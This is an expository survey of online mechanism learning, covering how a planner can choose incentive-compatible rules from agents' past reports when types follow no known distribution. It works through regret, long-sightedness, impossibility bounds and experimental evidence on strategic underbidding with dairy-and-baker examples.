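# Learning truthful mechanisms online when agents' types follow no known distribution

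## Choosing rules from past reports: the problem and its terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-writer does not. An auctioneer does not know what a bidder would pay, and a council that wants to put a clinic near its patients may not know where they live. Both have to ask, and the people who answer have a stake in the outcome. Nisan's 2007 textbook chapter, *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, likens the work to engineering, because the designer starts with a desired collective decision and looks for rules under which selfish people will bring it about.

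Most classical theory concerns a rule used once, and economists usually assume that the designer knows the probability distribution of people's private information. Online mechanism learning drops both assumptions. The designer, or *social planner*, chooses a rule in each round, using people's answers from earlier rounds to choose better ones. The planner isn't given a distribution, and there may not be one. "Online" is used in the computer science sense, meaning that the planner makes decisions one at a time, each before the next piece of data arrives.

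### A seller with one item a day

A dairy sells one crate of milk to a baker each morning. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) uses a similar bakery as its example, which can illustrate most of the terms.

Suppose the baker would pay at most $6 for today's crate. This is her *type*, the private information an agent holds in a given round. The number she gives the dairy is her *report*, or in a sale her bid, and she reports truthfully if it equals her type. A *mechanism* is a rule, possibly randomized, that turns the reports of one round into an outcome. Here the outcome is who gets the crate and who pays what.

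One mechanism is a posted price. The dairy sets a price p, and if the baker bids at least p, she gets the crate and pays p. Otherwise there is no sale. If p is $4, she gains $2 by bidding $4 or more and nothing by bidding less. If p is $8, a winning bid would leave her $2 worse off. In both cases no bid does better than her true value of $6, because her bid determines whether she buys but not the price. If the dairy instead charged her whatever she bid, a truthful bid of $6 would gain her nothing, so she would bid less.

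The *objective* is the planner's score for an outcome. For the dairy it might be revenue, but it need not involve money. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, describe a local government that moves clinics or libraries every day and wants them close to the residents who use them most. A resident's type is her location. In another of their examples, the planner sells permits to firms, and the objective is the firms' benefit minus a harm, such as pollution, that becomes known only after the round. The objective can therefore change from round to round, and the planner may not know it until the round is over.

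The *mechanism class*, written Π, is the set of mechanisms the planner chooses from. If the dairy considers prices from $0 to $10 in ten-cent steps, Π has 101 members. The class grows quickly when the planner has several things to decide. If three clinics can each go at any of 11 points along a street, there are 11³, or 1,331, possible placements.

### Three definitions of a truthful rule

Write $\theta_i$ for agent i's type, $b_i$ for her report, and $\theta_{-i}$ and $b_{-i}$ for everybody else's. Let $u_i(\theta_i, s)$ be her utility from outcome s, and let

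$$U_i(b_i, b_{-i}; \theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi(b_i, b_{-i})}\, u_i(\theta_i, s)$$

be what she can expect from mechanism π when she reports $b_i$ and her type is really $\theta_i$.

A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC) if telling the truth is best whatever the others report:

$$U_i(\theta_i, b_{-i}; \theta_i) \ge U_i(b_i, b_{-i}; \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, b_i, b_{-i}.$$

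It is *Nash incentive compatible* (NIC) if telling the truth is best when all the others tell the truth, for every possible set of true types:

$$U_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i) \ge U_i(b_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i}, b_i.$$

It is *Bayes-Nash incentive compatible* (BNIC) if telling the truth is best on average over a known distribution D of the others' types, again supposing the others are truthful:

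$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i} \sim D}\, U_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i} \sim D}\, U_i(b_i, \theta_{-i}; \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, b_i.$$

Each condition implies the next, but BNIC does not imply NIC. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays half her report. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and has an expected gain of r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. The rule is therefore BNIC. It is not NIC, because a bidder with value 0.8 whose rival reports 0.2 pays 0.4 if she is truthful and about 0.1 if she reports just above 0.2. Under a different distribution, truthful reporting may not be optimal even on average, so BNIC is of little direct use to a planner who does not know the distribution.

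DSIC and NIC are equivalent in a single round if each agent cares only about her own type and the outcome. Any report the others might make is also a type they might truthfully have, so both conditions cover the same cases. Nisan proves the general form of this result, calling NIC "ex-post Nash". Over many rounds the two conditions differ, because another agent's behaviour can react to what happened earlier.

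### The repeated protocol

Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 model has n agents and T rounds, and agents may skip rounds. Each round t goes as follows:

1. The planner picks a mechanism $\pi_t$, usually at random, with probabilities that depend on all past reports and past objectives.
2. The agents taking part see $\pi_t$ and report their types, truthfully or not.
3. The planner runs $\pi_t$ on the reports $b_t$ and draws an outcome $s_t$.
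4. Each participant receives her utility, $u_i(\theta_{i,t}, s_t)$.
5. The planner learns the round's objective function $G_t$ and scores $G_t(\theta_t, s_t)$.

The planner sees the function $G_t$ in step 5 but not the true types, and so may not know the score. The planner can still feed the reports into $G_t$ to work out how every candidate in Π would have done that day. A dairy that received a bid of $6 can tell that a price of $5.90 would have brought in $5.90 and a price of $6.10 nothing. A seller who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers without collecting bids learns only one bit per buyer, sold or not sold (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet, 2018, *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*). Bids give far more information, provided that they are true.

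Even if every mechanism in Π is truthful on its own, step 1 makes later mechanisms depend on current reports, so an agent who expects to return may gain by misreporting now to influence them.

In this model, agents may see the whole history, including everyone's true types so far, and they know their own types in future rounds. Assuming they know this much makes the resulting guarantee stronger. If truth-telling is the best plan for an agent who knows all this, it is also the best plan for one who knows less, since she has fewer ways of lying to choose from.

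### Regret

How good is the planner's sequence of choices? The usual yardstick is the single best mechanism in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi(\theta_t)}\, G_t(\theta_t, s) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t(\theta_t, s_t) \right).$$

The first term is the total that the best fixed member of Π would have earned on the true types, and the second is the total the planner earned on average. In the following invented five-day run, the dairy's class contains three prices, $4, $6 and $8.

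| Day | Baker's value | Dairy's price | Dairy's revenue | Always $4 | Always $6 | Always $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $6 | $6 | $4 | $6 | $8 |
| 2 | $5 | $6 | $0 | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $6 | $8 | $0 | $4 | $6 | $0 |
| 4 | $8 | $6 | $6 | $4 | $6 | $8 |
| 5 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $16 | $20 | $18 | $16 |

The best fixed price was $4, so the regret is $4. Someone who could foresee each day and pick the best of the three prices every morning would have made $30, but regret compares the planner only with the best fixed price. If no single mechanism in the class does well, the planner can have low regret and still do poorly.

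The aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, written o(T). If regret is √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Regret is measured against agents' true types because regret measured against their reports can be low even when the seller earns almost nothing. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) gives the example of a buyer who refuses every price above some tiny ε. An ordinary learning algorithm lowers its price to ε and has low regret on the purchase record, because ε was the best price against that behaviour. Its regret against the buyer's true value is large. That benchmark is realistic, because a buyer who faces a fixed price gains nothing by pretending and so would have been truthful.

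### What "adversarial" means

The guarantees sought here are adversarial, meaning that the regret bound must hold for every sequence of types and objectives. By convention, an *oblivious adversary* fixes the whole sequence before round one. Values may drift upwards for a year, collapse in a week, or follow whatever pattern is worst for the planner's algorithm. The adversary may know the algorithm in full, but it cannot react to the planner's random draws.

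That restriction helps only if the planner randomises. If the dairy's algorithm were deterministic, someone could work out each day's price in advance and choose values to defeat it, setting the value one cent below the price whenever the algorithm would post $6 or $8, and at $9 whenever it would post $4. The dairy would then sell only on its $4 days. Always charging $4 would have made a sale every day, and always charging $8 would have doubled the dairy's revenue. However the days divide, the regret averages at least $2 a day, no matter how long the algorithm runs.

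Agents act in their own interest: a baker wants cheap milk and has no wish to raise the dairy's regret for its own sake. In the pricing problem of Amin and colleagues, nature may be adversarial, but the buyer always maximises her own surplus. A planner can therefore discourage agents from lying by making lies reduce their surplus, which would not deter someone willing to accept any loss to do damage.

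The values are fixed in advance, but the bids the planner learns from are not. A baker who lost yesterday's crate may bid differently today even if the baker's value is the same. Huh and Kandasamy stress this in their 2025 paper, where the learning algorithm has to handle bids that respond to past prices even though the values do not.

Dropping the assumption of a distribution can also make a problem too hard to learn. In *bilateral trade*, a broker stands between one seller and one buyer, each with a private value for the item. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) explains that the broker can learn the most profitable mechanism very quickly if the values are independent draws from one unknown distribution, but that no algorithm achieves sublinear regret against the standard adversary. The broker's class of mechanisms is much richer than a list of prices,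 and no short set of parameters describes it. Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 result assumes a finite Π. For infinite classes, they suggest using a fine enough grid instead and accounting for the error separately.

### How far ahead an agent looks

An agent who returns adds up her utility over the rounds in which she takes part, with a weight $w_i(t)$ on round t that shrinks as she discounts the future. If she takes part in rounds 1, 4 and 9, say, her total is

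$$w_i(1)\, u_i(\theta_{i,1}, s_1) + w_i(4)\, u_i(\theta_{i,4}, s_4) + w_i(9)\, u_i(\theta_{i,9}, s_9).$$

The whole scheme is NIC if, when all other agents report truthfully in every round, no plan of reports gives an agent a larger expected sum of utilities than reporting truthfully in every round. A *myopic* agent, who considers only the current round, has no reason to misreport if each mechanism in Π is truthful on its own.

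Everyone else lies somewhere on a scale that Huh and Kandasamy call *long-sightedness*:

$$\alpha = \max_{i,t}\; \min\left( \frac{w_i(t) + w_i(t+1) + \dots + w_i(T)}{w_i(t)},\; m_i \right).$$

The first quantity in the minimum is the total weight of the rounds from t onwards, divided by the weight of the present round. The second, $m_i$, is the number of times she appears.

- A baker with a discount factor of 0.9 counts each day at nine tenths of the day before. From any day on, the weights are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so forth, which never reaches 10, so α is at most 10 however long she stays.
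- A baker who does not discount at all but comes only 50 times has α of at most 50, even if the sales run for a million days.

An agent who discounts at 0.9 and appears four times gets the smaller number, 4. Because α takes the maximum over agents i, one patient agent who appears often sets it for the entire population.

The measure is conservative because its first part counts every round up to T, including those an agent misses. A baker who comes only on Mondays and discounts at 0.9 a day values next week's visit at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of this week's. She effectively cares about 1.9 visits, but her α may be as high as 10.

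The worst case is an agent who appears in every round and does not discount future utility, so that α equals T. Amin and colleagues prove that every pricing algorithm has regret proportional to T against such a strategic buyer. The problem is therefore solvable only if α is limited.

### Where the problem comes from

This line of work starts with Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton's *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), which studies a seller with unlimited copies of an item, such as a song, and a stream of buyers who each want one. It covers three cases: all buyers share one value, the values are independent draws from one distribution, or an oblivious adversary picks them. The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* calls it the first paper to bring regret minimisation into mechanism design. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give its regret for arbitrary value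 sequences as order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Two years later Blum and Hartline, in *Near-optimal online auctions*, studied identical items sold to bidders who arrive one at a time. Their auction earns a constant fraction of the best possible profit, minus an amount proportional to the highest bid. The auctioneer does not need to know the range of bids beforehand.

In both papers each buyer comes once. If the price depends only on earlier buyers, a newcomer cannot influence the price she faces, so she has no reason to lie. In 2013 Amin and colleagues studied a buyer who returns many times. Their motive was online advertising, where one advertiser may bid on thousands of page views a day and is often the only bidder. They defined *strategic regret* as the revenue the seller would earn from a truthful buyer at the best fixed price, minus the revenue it earns from a buyer who maximizes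 her own long-run gain. They showed how to keep it sublinear when the buyer discounts future gains enough and her value is either constant or drawn from a fixed distribution.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) then addressed auctions with adversarial values. It obtained small regret when no single bidder appears in a constant fraction of the rounds, or when bidders are impatient. The minimum inside α combines these two conditions into one number. Huh and Kandasamy (2024) moved from auctions to mechanisms in general, so the same method covers prices, permits and clinics. Regret is sublinear whenever α grows more slowly than T and the planner can find some rule, good or bad for the objective, under which every lie leaves the liar worse off.

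## How agents manipulate a rule that learns from their reports

Suppose the dairy sells one crate a day to the same baker for 100 days. Each crate is worth 1 to her, in units of ten dollars, and she values later gains as much as immediate ones. The dairy can charge 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It charges 0.5 on the first day. Each day after that, it charges whichever of the four prices would have earned the most from all her bids so far.

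On any single day the baker can do no better than bid 1, because the dairy sets the price before she bids. But over 100 days, bidding 1 every day is a poor strategy. She gets the first crate for 0.5. The best price against a bid of 1 is 1, so the dairy charges 1 from day two on, and she buys the other 99 crates at exactly what they are worth to her. Her total gain is 0.5.

Now suppose she bids 0.25 every day. She loses the first crate because the price is 0.5. Given bids of 0.25, the dairy's best price is 0.25, so from day two she gains 0.75 a day, or 74.25 in total. The dairy's revenue falls from 99.5 to 24.75.

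No other plan earns her more. If she misses at least one crate, she buys at most 99, each for at least 0.25, and gains at most 74.25. If she buys all 100, her first bid must be at least 0.5, which keeps the second price at 0.5 or above. Her second bid must then also be at least 0.5, and so on to the end, so she gains at most 50. She gains exactly 50 by bidding 0.5 throughout.

| Baker's bid every day | Her total gain | Dairy's revenue | Regret computed from her bids | Regret on her true values |
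|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 74.25 | 24.75 | 0.25 | 75.25 |

The baker doesn't need much patience to gain from lying. Over only two days of trading, bidding 0.25 earns her 0.75, while bidding honestly earns 0.5. Over the full 100 days, lying still earns 0.75 and honesty 0.5 if she values each day's earnings at half the previous day's. Bidding 0.5 every day requires even less patience. It earns 0.5 on the first day, the same as bidding honestly, and another 0.5 on every later day, when bidding honestly earns nothing. So she does better to lie unless she ignores the future entirely.

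### What the dairy sees

The fourth column of the table is the one a dairy could compute for itself. If the baker always bids 0.25, the best fixed price against her bids is 0.25, which would have brought in 25 over 100 days. The dairy took in 24.75, so the regret computed from its log is 0.25. Against her true values, a fixed price of 1 would have brought in 100, so the regret is 75.25. The regret computed from the log is lower in both dishonest runs than in the honest one.

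A more sophisticated statistic would not help, because a baker to whom a crate really is worth 0.25 would also bid 0.25 every day and leave identical records. With that baker, the dairy would have done nearly as well as it could. So a planner can't establish truthfulness afterwards by inspecting the reports. The planner has to design the mechanism so that agents report truthfully, or else get evidence about their types from another source, such as what the baker charges for bread.

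This crude updating rule is a case of the "empirical pricing" that Huang and colleagues warn against when bidders return. Hedge, a standard randomised learner, has the same fault. It picks each price with probability proportional to exp(η × what that price would have earned so far), where η is a step size. With η = 0.5, the honest baker gains about 3.0 over the 100 days, and the baker who always bids 0.25 gains about 66.4. Hedge adjusts its prices more gradually, so the underbidding baker misses 11 or 12 crates instead of one. In general, as Amin and colleagues observe, the smaller a learner's regret, the faster it arrives at the price a deceptive buyer wants.

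They also consider *policy regret*, a stricter benchmark from the learning literature that accounts for an opponent who reacts to the learner's actions. This doesn't solve the problem, because a buyer who refuses every price above 0.25 regardless of what the seller has done isn't reacting to the seller, and against such a buyer policy regret equals ordinary regret.

### Lies that cost nothing

The baker gave up a crate, but when no money changes hands, an agent may lose nothing by lying. Suppose a clinic van can park at either end of a 5 km street, and each evening the council picks the next day's spot by minimising the total distance to all the homes residents have reported so far. Ana lives at km 1 and Ben at km 3. With honest reports, the total is 4 km a day if the van parks at km 0 and 6 km if it parks at km 5, so the van goes to km 0 and Ben walks 3 km. If Ben reports that he lives at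 km 5, the daily totals become 6 km and 4 km, so the van goes to km 5. Ben then walks 2 km and Ana walks 4 km.

The council chose each day's spot before hearing that day's reports, so Ben risked nothing by lying. Huh and Kandasamy call such a rule a *posted-location mechanism*. It is trivially truthful in a single round because the reports don't affect the outcome.

### A limit on every design

No updating rule can both keep the baker honest and learn her value if she comes every day and doesn't discount. Proposition 3.4 in the revised version of Huh and Kandasamy's paper makes this exact. One buyer is present in every round, and each round the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, which may be random and may depend on past reports in any way. The class Π includes the prices ½ and 1, and the buyer's type in each round is 0, ½ or 1. If truth-telling is her best plan for every such sequence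 of types, then the regret is at least α/4 for some sequence. Without discounting, α = T, so the bound is T/4.

A seller who sees only reports can't tell a buyer of one type from a buyer of another type who imitates her. The proof relies on this fact, which also made the dairy's log fail. In the undiscounted case, consider two buyers, one who values every item at 1 and one who values every item at ½. Let $r_1$ and $r_{1/2}$ be the seller's average revenue per round from each of them when they report truthfully, and let $x$ be the fraction of rounds in which the ½ buyer gets the item.

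1. The buyer with value 1, reporting honestly, buys at every price and gains $1 - r_1$ per round on average.
2. If she reports ½ in every round instead, she faces exactly the prices and sales that the ½ buyer would have faced. She gets the item in a fraction $x$ of rounds and pays $r_{1/2}$ per round, so she gains $x - r_{1/2}$.
3. Honesty must be her best plan, so $1 - r_1 \ge x - r_{1/2}$.
4. The honest ½ buyer never pays more than ½ for an item, so $r_{1/2} \le x/2$, or $x \ge 2r_{1/2}$. Putting this into step 3 gives $1 - r_1 \ge r_{1/2}$.
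5. The best fixed price earns 1 per round from the first buyer and ½ from the second. The seller's regret per round is therefore $1 - r_1$ in one case and $\tfrac12 - r_{1/2}$ in the other. By step 4, these add up to at least $r_{1/2} + \tfrac12 - r_{1/2} = \tfrac12$.

The seller's per-round losses against the two buyers add up to at least ½, so the seller loses at least ¼ per round against one of them, or at least T/4 over T rounds.

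Step 4 limits the seller because it must give the buyer with value 1 a discount at least as large as the revenue it collects from the buyer with value ½. Otherwise, she will pretend her value is ½. A seller who ignores all reports and tosses a fair coin each day to set the price at ½ or 1 loses exactly ¼ per day in expectation against each of these buyers. No truthful scheme can guarantee a smaller loss against this pair, whether it has 100 days of data or a million.

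If the buyer discounts, the same steps work with averages that weight each round by how much she cares about it. The seller's weighted average shortfall is then at least ¼ against one of the buyers. The seller counts every round in full, and no round's shortfall is negative, because an honest buyer never pays more than her value. The regret is therefore at least ¼ times the sum of the weights, scaled so that the first round has weight 1. With a constant discount rate, that sum is α. (For irregular discounting, the proof has the buyer value the item at 0 until the round from which the future weighs most.) A baker who discounts at 0.9 a day has α just under 10, so the bound is about 2.5 however long the dairy trades, and a loss of that size is soon negligible.

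### Letting the buyer lie does not remove the limit

Theorem 3 of Amin and colleagues rules out most of what a seller might hope to gain by letting the buyer lie, anticipating how, and pricing accordingly. For any pricing algorithm, there is a buyer, maximising her own long-run gain, against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$, where $T_\gamma$ is the sum of her discount weights. If she doesn't discount, the bound is T/12. The bound holds even when the buyer's value never changes, as in the proof.

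The argument reduces the whole run to one imaginary round. In that round a buyer names a value v. The seller considers the run that a buyer of value v would have produced by playing her own best strategy, draws a day from it at random, and gives the buyer that day's price and outcome. Days that matter more to the buyer are more likely to be drawn. Nobody gains by naming a false value, because she would be swapping her own best strategy for one that suits a buyer with a different value. A two-type comparison like the one above, with values ¼ and ½, then shows that the seller falls short by at least 1/12 for one of them.

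One step of the proof is harder than in the truthful case because a strategic buyer may knowingly overpay on one day to get better prices later. For example, she might do so if the seller charges 1 today and promises free items forever to anyone who accepts. The seller's revenue that day exceeds the item's value to the buyer, so the daily shortfalls can be negative. Amin and colleagues prove separately that a buyer's best plan is worth at least as much to her without discounting as with it, which is enough to prove the bound. The more general bound has a smaller constant, 1/12 instead of 1/4.

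Amin and colleagues illustrate the limit with a seller who draws every price at random, regardless of the past. The buyer then has no reason to lie, and the seller soon has a good estimate of what she would pay. But if the buyer doesn't discount future gains, the seller can't profit from the estimate, because the buyer changes her behaviour as soon as prices depend on it. The pricing algorithms of Amin and colleagues avoid this problem only for buyers who discount enough.

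Both results concern one buyer facing posted prices. When buyers compete, one who bids too low may lose the item to a rival, but she still has a reason to underbid. In a second-price auction with a reserve price, the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is greater, so a bidder can gain by bringing the reserve down. Abeille, Calauzenes and El Karoui (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, show that a buyer who knows that the seller sets the reserve to maximise revenue does better to bid below her value, even in auctions regarded as truthful. In the case they study most closely, all the buyers shade their bids in this way in equilibrium and get the same payoff as in a first-price auction with no reserve.

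### Do people hold back in practice?

The best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 282 students at the University of St. Gallen and ran 1,410 pairings of one buyer with one seller, each lasting up to ten periods. The item was worth either 100 or 50 per period to the buyer. The buyer knew the value, but the seller knew only that there was a 60% chance it was 100.

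In the version closest to the dairy's problem, the seller rented out the item each period and set each price after seeing how the buyer had responded to the earlier ones. A buyer who pays 80 reveals that she is the 100 type and should expect to pay more from then on. The theory behind the experiment (Hart and Tirole, 1988) therefore predicts that she will refuse any price above 50 until the last period, and that the seller, anticipating this, will charge 50 until then.

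As feared, sellers held or raised the price after a sale above 50 in 90% of the 390 pairings. Buyers were less strategic. The buyer refused every price above 50 through period nine in only 39% of the pairings with a high-value buyer. Refusing seems to have helped, since these buyers earned 379.92 on average, against 213.65 for the other high-value buyers. Some of that gap may be luck, because a buyer whose seller never asked for more than 50 also counted as a refuser. High-value buyers who described themselves as patient were about 18 percentage points more likely to hold out, which fits the role of α in the theory.

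Buehler and colleagues also ran a version in which sellers had to fix all ten rental prices in advance, and buyers knew that refusing could not bring the price down. Buyers then accepted about 60% of first-period offers, compared with 25% when sellers could react. Sellers also earned less when they could react (337.48 against 385.32), which is in the direction the theory predicts. Opening prices may have differed between the two versions, so holding back may not explain the whole drop in acceptances.

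When the item was sold once instead of rented, and sellers could again change their prices, 72% of high-value buyers waited until the price was low enough for a low-value buyer. Waiting for a price to fall is familiar from ordinary shopping. Hiding one's value through a series of small purchases takes more foresight, and is the manipulation that matters for a learning mechanism. The sellers were also students, not algorithms, and the stakes were modest, with average total pay of 32 Swiss francs in the rental sessions. A firm that bids by software in thousands of auctions a day has more to gain from manipulation and more chances to learn how by trial and error.

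There is little evidence from real markets, and the most relevant studies mostly measured something else. Amin and colleagues cite Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), who found that strategic bidding in search-advertising auctions reduced the seller's revenue. But those advertisers were mainly reacting to one another's bids, not trying to lower a price that the seller would learn from them.

Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, ran twelve field experiments with a large American web publisher between August and December 2017. They paired similar advertising slots and introduced a reserve price for one slot in each pair. Revenue rose by 32% on average. (The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, gives 35%.) Advertisers responded by bidding more, apparently because they needed to win some minimum number of slots to reach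 enough people. But the publisher raised its reserves just once and kept them there for about six weeks, so advertisers had no sign that bidding less would lower their reserves. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how advertisers bid when bidding less does lower the reserve.

In an earlier live test, *An Empirical Study of Reserve Price Optimisation in Real-Time Bidding*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2014) adjusted reserves repeatedly on a working advertising platform. In their simplified model of the contest, the winning bidder's best response is to lower her bid little by little and raise it again when she loses, while the publisher keeps its reserve just under her bid. They never saw the market settle where the model predicted, which they attributed to constant turnover among bidders and the variety of their strategies. They also checked whether higher reserves drove bidders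 away, and found no significant loss of bidders.

Advertisers suspect sellers of using their bids against them. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests in which a buyer alters her own bids slightly and looks for an effect on her later reserves. These tests don't measure how many buyers shade their bids. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* points out that for some distributions of values, higher bids can lead to a lower reserve, so a buyer may gain by overbidding. Suppose a buyer bids $1 half the time and $3 half the time. A reserve of $3 earns $1.50 per auction on average and a reserve of $1 earns $1, so the seller picks $3. If she adds $1.20 to every bid, the choice is between $2.20, which always sells, and $4.20, which sells half the time and earns $2.10 on average. The seller picks $2.20, and a planner who looks only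 for suspiciously low bids would miss the manipulation.

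## Deciding which kind of truthfulness to require

The baker lied even though each day's rule, taken alone, was truthful. A planner therefore has to decide what truthfulness should mean across all the rounds. The options differ mostly in their assumptions about the other agents.

### Why dominant strategies are usually too much to ask

The strictest choice is DSIC for the whole run, which requires that reporting truthfully in every round be each agent's best plan, whatever plans the others follow. This is hard to achieve because the others' plans may react to earlier events.

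Suppose the dairy now brings two crates a day to two bakers, Rosa and Tom, and a crate is worth $10 to each of them every day. The dairy charges either $4 or $9 a crate. To stop the bakers from manipulating their own prices, it sets Rosa's price from Tom's bids and Tom's price from Rosa's. Both pay $4 on day one. After that, each faces whichever price would have earned more from the other baker's bids so far.

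The mechanism is DSIC on each day because each baker faces a posted price. It is also NIC over the 100 days. If Tom bids truthfully whatever happens, Rosa cannot change the prices she will face, so she can do no better than bid $10. When both are truthful, each pays $4 on day one and $9 on each later day, for a total gain of $105.

Now suppose Tom bids $5 until he sees Rosa bid $9 or more, and then bids $10 every day. If Rosa is truthful, she pays $4 on the first two days and $9 on the remaining 98, and gains $110. If she bids $5 every day, Tom's bids never rise, she pays $4 for all 100 crates, and she gains $600. Bidding truthfully is no longer her best plan, although her price is never calculated from her own bids.

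Hiding the bids would not solve the problem, because Tom could still react to his own price, which jumps to $9 on day two if Rosa bid $10 on day one. Huang and colleagues warn that such reactions can make a single lie profitable, even though many learning algorithms barely respond to any single bid. One bid can change all of a rival's later bids, and together those can move the price a long way. For auctions with several bidders, Huang and colleagues therefore assume that each bidder sees only her own outcomes, and they add noise to each auction so that those outcomes reveal little about anyone else's bid.

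To restore dominance, a penalty for lying would have to outweigh whatever the liar could gain from other agents' reactions in all later rounds. That gain can be large, because a planner who wants to learn must let many reports together change the rule substantially. There are exceptions in special models. *The Strategic LQG System* (2018) gives a payment scheme that makes truth-telling a weakly dominant strategy over time for agents with linear dynamics, quadratic utilities and Gaussian noise, but an arbitrary sequence of types has no such structure.

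### Online Nash incentive compatibility

Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 paper settles for less, namely the NIC condition for whole runs from the first section. Let $\theta_i$ also stand for agent i's plan of always reporting the truth, $\sigma_i'$ for any plan, which may react to everything that has happened so far, and $V_i$ for her expected discounted total utility. The condition is then

$$V_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge V_i(\sigma_i', \theta_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every plan } \sigma_i'.$$

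Huh and Kandasamy require this for every population of agents in the class the planner considers. A population includes every agent's types in every round, when each agent takes part, and how much each discounts the future. Because the inequality holds for each population separately, Rosa doesn't need to guess how much Tom values crates. Even if she knew both her own and Tom's future types, she would still do best by telling the truth, as long as she did not know the planner's future random draws.

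Most work on mechanisms that run over time gives a weaker guarantee. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) charges each agent the cost that her presence imposes on the others. Truth-telling is then a best response whatever the others' current types, but only on average over future types, so an agent may regret her report once she learns more. The paper also assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents and the planner agree on the probabilities of the initial types.

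The definition of online NIC compares agents' plans starting from round one, so it does not cover what an agent should do after somebody has lied. *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (2010) considers a stronger condition, under which truth-telling remains a best response after false reports. Huh and Kandasamy's scheme also meets this condition, because their proof never assumes that earlier reports were true. One false report therefore gives nobody else a reason to lie, provided everyone expects truthful reports from then on.

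A planner should also ask whether truth-telling is the only best plan or one of several. The inequality allows ties, and the dairy's scheme has many. When the price is $4, Rosa gets the same crate at the same price whether she bids $5 or $10. Under Huh and Kandasamy's scheme, every lie lowers the liar's payoff in the round she tells it, so no lie does as well as the truth.

### How much the assumption about others matters

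NIC assumes that everyone else is truthful. Huh and Kandasamy's proof uses this assumption to ensure that the others' later reports do not depend on what an agent does, and that truth-telling is best for her within the current round. If every mechanism in Π is DSIC, as in every mechanism class discussed so far, the second condition holds without the assumption. The others then need not be truthful, as long as their reports do not depend on what she does. For example, if Tom always bids half his value, Rosa's best plan is still to tell the truth.

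*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) builds this weaker assumption into its definition of truthfulness. Experts forecast a series of events, the planner selects one expert's forecast in each round, and each expert wants to be selected. An expert may hold any beliefs about the events and the others' forecasts, as long as she treats the rounds as independent. She can therefore believe that a rival forecasts badly or dishonestly, but not that a rival will retaliate. Truth-telling is then strictly best for her, however much weight she puts on later rounds. Regret grows roughly as √(TN) over T rounds with N experts.

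This does not contradict the previous section's result that no truthful pricing scheme works for a buyer who returns every day and does not discount the future, because the forecasting planner sees each event happen and can score the forecasts against it, but the dairy never finds out what a crate was worth to the baker.

### What Bayesian and approximate guarantees give up

If an adversary picks the types, there is no distribution D for BNIC to average over, so the inequality that defines it has no meaning. Each agent's own beliefs could replace D, but the planner would then have to know them. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) traces this objection to the economist Robert Wilson, who argued in 1985 that some information is too private to treat as common knowledge.

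Beliefs also change as people use a mechanism. The first section's auction, in which the winner pays half her bid, is truthful only for a bidder who knows nothing about her rival beyond the distribution of the rival's value. After a week of watching that rival make the same low bid every day, she will bid below her own value.

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives an example in which the buyer walks away. Demand for a good is low or high with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at either 1 or 1/2, and the probability that the value is 1 is 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high.

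A buyer with value 1 thinks high demand has probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 thinks it has probability 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. Both expect to break even, so they are willing to take part. But if demand stays the same and the seller repeats the offer, a buyer learns the state from one purchase. She then keeps taking the good for free if demand is low and stops buying if it is high. Doval and Smolin prove that when the seller's hidden information doesn't affect what the good is worth to each buyer, the seller can do no better in the long run than use the best mechanism for a state that everyone knows. Incentives that depend on agents' ignorance are therefore a poor choice for a repeated mechanism.

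Approximate truthfulness has two main versions. The first caps what an agent can gain by lying, which does little to keep the reports accurate. If Tom always bids $5 and Rosa's true value is $10, she gains nothing by bidding $5, so her bid satisfies even a cap of zero despite being $5 too low.

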